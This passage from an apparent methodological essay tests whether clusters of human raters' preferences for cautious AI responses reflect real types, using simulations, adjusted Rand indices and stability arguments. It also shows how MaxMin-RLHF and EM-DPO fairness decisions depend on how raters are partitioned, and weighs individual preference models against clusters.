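The last three rows have the same overall share of cautious choices, and the last two also have the same correlations. The real raters differ clearly from the scrambled ones, so the difference claim passes easily. The types claim fails because 196 real raters fall in the middle. Two types would leave about 96 people there, while a smooth population would leave between 180 and 225 in most simulations. The artificial data sets also produce two classes at about 70% and 30%, with the same high membership probabilities. Broockman and Lauderdale used simulations in the same way to discredit the voter types.

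If the real number had been 100, the analyst could have rejected this smooth population. That would not establish that there are exactly two types, since a different smooth population might also have few people in the middle. If there were more than two clusters, it also would not show which ones are distinct. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) points out that testing whether any clusters exist is fundamentally different from testing whether two particular clusters differ.

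### Predicting answers that the model has not seen

The analyst can also test the types claim by comparing the two-class model with a continuous one on new answers. Each model learns from 15 of a rater's choices and predicts the other five. The continuous model gives each rater a personal probability, pulled towards one half because 15 choices are limited evidence. If someone made $k$ cautious choices out of $n$, the prediction for the next one is

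$$\frac{k+2}{n+4}$$

For someone who chose cautiously all 15 times, the continuous model predicts 89% cautious choices. The two-class model can never predict more than about 71%, the average for its cautious class. For someone who chose cautiously in eight of the 15, the continuous model predicts 53% and the two-class model 58%.

Both models predict the rater's choice correctly 67% of the time, because both predict a cautious choice for anyone with at least eight cautious choices. The analyst therefore needs to compare the probabilities the models assign to the held-out answers. The continuous model gives a typical held-out answer a probability of 54.4%, compared with 53.5% for the two-class model. The gap is small, but across 3,000 held-out answers it is more than four times its standard error.

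The claim that people fall into distinct types fails this test if the continuous model predicts at least as well as the model with classes. A tie is not enough to support the claim, because a model with four or five classes can closely approximate a population that varies smoothly. The claim that people differ at all fails if neither model predicts better than a single set of probabilities for everyone, which here would give each answer a probability of 50%.

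### Repeating the analysis on split samples

To test the recurrence claim on new people, the analyst divides the 600 raters at random into halves of 300, fits a two-class model to each half, and uses both models to classify the same 300 people. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a comparison has to look at which people are together. The *adjusted Rand index* does this by counting pairs of people. In the notation of Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, it equals

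$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-PQ/N}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $P$ and $Q$ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second models, respectively, put in the same cluster, and $T$ is the number that both models put in the same cluster. $PQ/N$ is the value of $T$ expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical clusters and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The two models classify the 300 people as follows:

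| | Cautious in model B | Bold in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious in model A | 146 | 8 |
| Bold in model A | 6 | 140 |

There are 44,850 pairs. Model A puts 22,366 of them together and model B 22,354, and they agree on 20,358. Chance alone would give about 11,148, so the index is

$$\frac{20{,}358-11{,}148}{22{,}360-11{,}148}\approx0.82$$

The two models put 95% of the people in the same groups. The index is lower because it corrects for chance, and two random splits into halves would agree on many pairs.

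The index can be high even when a small cluster completely fails to reappear. Suppose two analyses of the 600 raters each find clusters of 290, 290 and 20 people. In the second analysis, ten members of the original small cluster have moved into each large one, and ten people from each large cluster have replaced them. The two small clusters have no members in common, yet the index is 0.87. Warrens and van der Hoef show that this happens because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a cluster's size, so large clusters dominate the result. They also give a version of the index for single clusters, and its value for the original 20 people is only 0.01. Anyone who wants to protect a minority should report this version for each cluster.

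### Why stable clusters can be artificial

The same test gives similar values on a smooth population, so an index of 0.82 is not strong support for the two clusters. In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explained why in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. Algorithms such as k-means try to minimise some quantity, such as the squared distance from people to their cluster's centre. If one solution has a lower value than all others in the whole population, the algorithm will find nearly the same solution in every large sample, whether or not the population contains clusters.

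In the simplest example, a population is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. For any number of clusters K, k-means minimizes the total squared distance from points to their cluster centers by cutting the line into K equal pieces. It is therefore stable in large samples whether K is 2, 5, or 50.

Another example from Ben-David and colleagues has two obvious clusters. Half the population is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half between 12 and 16. With K set to three, the algorithm has to split one of the blocks, and either split fits the population equally well. Which block it splits depends on chance differences between samples, so the result is unstable. If slightly more people belong to the upper block, splitting that block fits the population better. Three clusters then become stable in large samples, although the population has hardly changed and still has two blocks. Ben-David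 and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor way to choose the number of clusters.

That proof assumes an algorithm that always finds the best possible solution. Von Luxburg notes that k-means often stops at a solution that is only better than nearby ones, which can make stability more informative. If a population has two well-separated clusters and the analyst asks for three, different starting points can lead the algorithm to split different clusters, and this disagreement shows that K is too large. However, this argument assumes well-separated clusters, and the company has not yet established that it has them.

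Instability is still a good reason to reject clusters. If the two halves of the sample had given an index of 0.2, the recurrence claim would have failed. But to learn anything about types, the analyst has to compare the index with its value in the one-population simulations. Comparing it with scrambled answers would be misleading, because clusters of unrelated answers hardly ever recur, so even slices of a continuum would look stable by comparison.

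### New questions, later dates and other settings

A harder test is to ask the same people new questions. The company asks the 600 raters to make 20 more choices, clusters these separately, and counts how many people change clusters. If there were two types with the observed correlations, about 22 people would change and the adjusted Rand index would be 0.86. In a smooth population, about 107 would change and the index would be 0.41, because many people are close enough to the boundary that a few different answers move them across it. Among the invented raters, 110 change. The two clusters keep the same average profiles, so the company can still describe a cautious half and a bold half of its users, but it can't claim that individuals reliably belong to one or the other.

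The new questions should cover both the original topics and different ones. If people fall into the same clusters on medical questions but not on legal ones, the company has found differences in attitudes to medical advice, not in a general preference for caution.

A second survey a year later tests whether the clusters recur. It should include both the original raters and new ones. The claim fails if the profiles change, a cluster disappears, or the profiles return with different people in them. Any conclusion applies only to the population surveyed, as the studies of Swiss adults and students showed.

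The analyst should also vary K and the algorithm, mainly to test the claim that the clusters are distinct types. With three classes, the invented raters fall into groups of about 160, 280 and 160. The new middle class takes nearly half the members of each original class, as expected when a model cuts a continuum into more pieces. If the original two had been distinct types, a third class would have had little left to explain. Agreement between k-means and a mixture model is only weak support, since both use the same answers and can make the same mistake. If they strongly disagree about who belongs together, the clusters have clearly failed the test.

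### Circular tests and outside information

Analysts often support their clusters by showing that members of different clusters answered differently. This is circular, because the algorithm formed the clusters from those answers. Suppose 600 raters answered 20 questions by tossing coins, and an analyst put the half with more cautious answers in one cluster and the rest in the other. On every question, about 59% of the first cluster and 41% of the second would choose the cautious response. A standard test would typically give a p-value of around 0.00001 for each question, even though the raters' answers reflected no preferences.

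Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed the problem by repeatedly clustering 100 points from a single bell-shaped population. The usual test found differences far too often. Splitting the sample did not help, because an analyst who defines the clusters using half of the people still has to assign each person in the other half by that person's own answers. In the coin-tossing example, people with more heads would again go into one cluster and those with more tails into the other. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) also warns that significant differences may be artefacts of the clustering step.

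Gao and colleagues solved the problem for normally distributed data by restricting the comparison. The ordinary test compares the observed distance between two cluster averages with all the distances that chance could produce. Their test compares it only with chance distances from data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. In one example, the averages were 4 units apart. When the researchers moved the clusters closer together on the computer, the algorithm no longer found the same two clusters at distances below 2.8, so they compared 4 only with chance distances of at least 2.8. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method to test one variable at a time.

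These tests assume continuous, bell-shaped measurements, so they do not directly suit yes-or-no choices. It is simpler to form the clusters from ten of each rater's choices and compare them on the other ten. If the choices were coin tosses, the clusters would not differ systematically on the second ten. But even a valid test supports only the claim that the clusters differ. A continuum split in half will also pass, because its upper and lower halves have different averages.

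Testing the clusters against outside information, such as occupation or membership of an organisation, avoids the circularity. With 600 raters in two equal clusters, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a characteristic that 56% of one cluster and 44% of the other share. A link between the characteristic and the clusters supports the difference claim. It supports the types claim only if the characteristic changes abruptly at the boundary, for example between people who made nine cautious choices and people who made eleven. Only ties, identification or shared institutions that follow the clusters would support the community claim.

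### Matching the evidence to the use

The two clusters among the 600 raters fail the tests for types, but the company may still be able to use them. If it only wants to give people responses they like, it should test whether the clusters predict new choices better than a single model does, and whether a continuous model would do better at an acceptable cost. Zuccato and colleagues evaluated their film recommendations this way, by withholding some of people's ratings and checking the recommendations against them. The company should also test people who joined after the model was trained. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* warns that a fixed set of reward models can fail when new users want something that nobody in the training data wanted.

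If the company tells the public that users come in two kinds, it is making the types claim, which these data contradict. To describe the clusters by their values, it also needs labels that pass the matching and intruder tests adapted from topic models. If it invites "representatives of the cautious community" to help write its rules, it needs evidence that such a community exists and that its members accept those representatives, and better prediction is not evidence of either.

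### Protecting the worst-off cluster

Fairness rules that depend on clusters need more support than ordinary personalisation, because the partition can decide who wins. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and retrains the reward models, repeating both steps until the clusters settle. It then looks for the policy $\pi$, meaning a way for the language model to respond, that does the most for the worst-off cluster. Leaving out a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, the objective is

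$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{k}\ F_k(\pi)$$

where $F_k(\pi)$ is the average reward of cluster $k$ under the policy.

A single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. When simulated raters from one group outnumbered those from another by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's. In a test with 60 simulated raters, half from each of two groups, and the number of clusters set to two, the clustering step put every rater in the right cluster. The resulting policies had average win rates one to five percentage points above those of a single reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from each group. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be chance. More importantly, the data really did contain two groups, and the researchers knew that when they set the number of clusters.

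The next example shows what can happen when the partition is uncertain. A company compares policies P and Q for two clusters, A and B. It could also split B into two equal halves, B1 and B2:

| | A | B | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Policy Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Best possible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With clusters A and B, the worst-off cluster gets 0.5 under P and 0.6 under Q, so Q wins. If B is split into B1 and B2, the worst-off cluster gets 0.45 under P and 0.3 under Q, so P wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

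Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed EM-DPO, use a different rule. They minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between what a cluster gets and what it would get from the policy that suits it best:

$$R_k(\pi)=F_k(\pi_k^*)-F_k(\pi)$$

This avoids giving priority to a cluster merely because no policy can please it much, but the decision still depends on how people are divided into clusters. With A and B, the largest regret is 0.1 under P and 0.2 under Q, so the rule chooses P. After B is split, the largest regret is 0.45 under P, because B2 could have had 0.9, and 0.3 under Q, because B1 could have had 0.6, so the rule chooses Q. Splitting one cluster therefore reverses the decision under both rules, in opposite directions. Chidambaram and colleagues state that their aggregation step assumes that EM-DPO has identified each group's data correctly.

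Chakraborty and colleagues justify their rule with an egalitarian principle about the worst-off *individual*. Replacing individuals with cluster averages weakens that justification, because an average can hide badly served people, such as those in B1 under policy Q. Treating every person as a separate cluster would follow the principle exactly, but it would make the rule very sensitive to noise. If all 600 people were equally satisfied with 70% of responses and each judged 20, the lowest measured satisfaction would typically be about 35%. The company would adjust its model for someone whose low score was due to chance.

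A company can check how much the choice of partition matters by recalculating the winning policy under every partition that fits the data about equally well. If the same policy always wins, the choice hardly affects the decision. If the winner changes, choosing a partition amounts to choosing whom to favour, and the company should defend that choice openly instead of presenting it as a statistical result.

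### Doing without clusters

For the 600 raters, a model that places people on a scale describes the answers better than two types do. It puts someone with nine cautious choices close to someone with eleven instead of treating them as opposites, and the company doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. When people vary in many ways, a model of each individual can also serve someone whose combination of tastes no cluster shares.

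A hierarchical model is a compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, give each person an individual preference structure and pull it towards a shared one, so the estimates for people with few answers draw more on everyone else's. The model also allows a person to have no order between two options, whereas a standard ranking model orders every pair. In their comparisons on real data, this approach scored better on a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy. They also offer a version with clusters, so an analyst can use similar models with and without groups.

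Individual models need more data from each person. In the smooth population above, the typical error in estimating someone's probability of choosing cautiously is 17 percentage points after three choices and 9 after twenty. Reducing it to 5 takes 76 choices. Recording response times as well as choices can help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a transformer that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining. With choices alone, the simple transformer in its proof kept making errors for some people, however many examples it received. Adding response times solved the problem, since quick answers tend to signal strong preferences. The limit comes from that simple transformer rather than from choice data in general.

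Personal models are also harder to scrutinise. Outsiders can read descriptions of two clusters, test the labels and ask why one cluster gets fewer warnings, but they can't do this with 600 lists of numbers that each change the assistant for one person. The company could publish how responses vary along the main scales and let users inspect and correct their own settings, but this takes more work than publishing two profiles.

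A detailed profile also carries a greater privacy risk than a cluster label. The label puts a rater among about 300 others, but about 95% of the 600 raters would have a sequence of 20 choices that nobody else shares, so someone who knew a person's choices from another source could find that person's record. Response times would reveal still more. A company can reduce the risk by storing only a user's position on one or two scales, though this coarser profile predicts less well, or by keeping the detailed profile on the user's own device.
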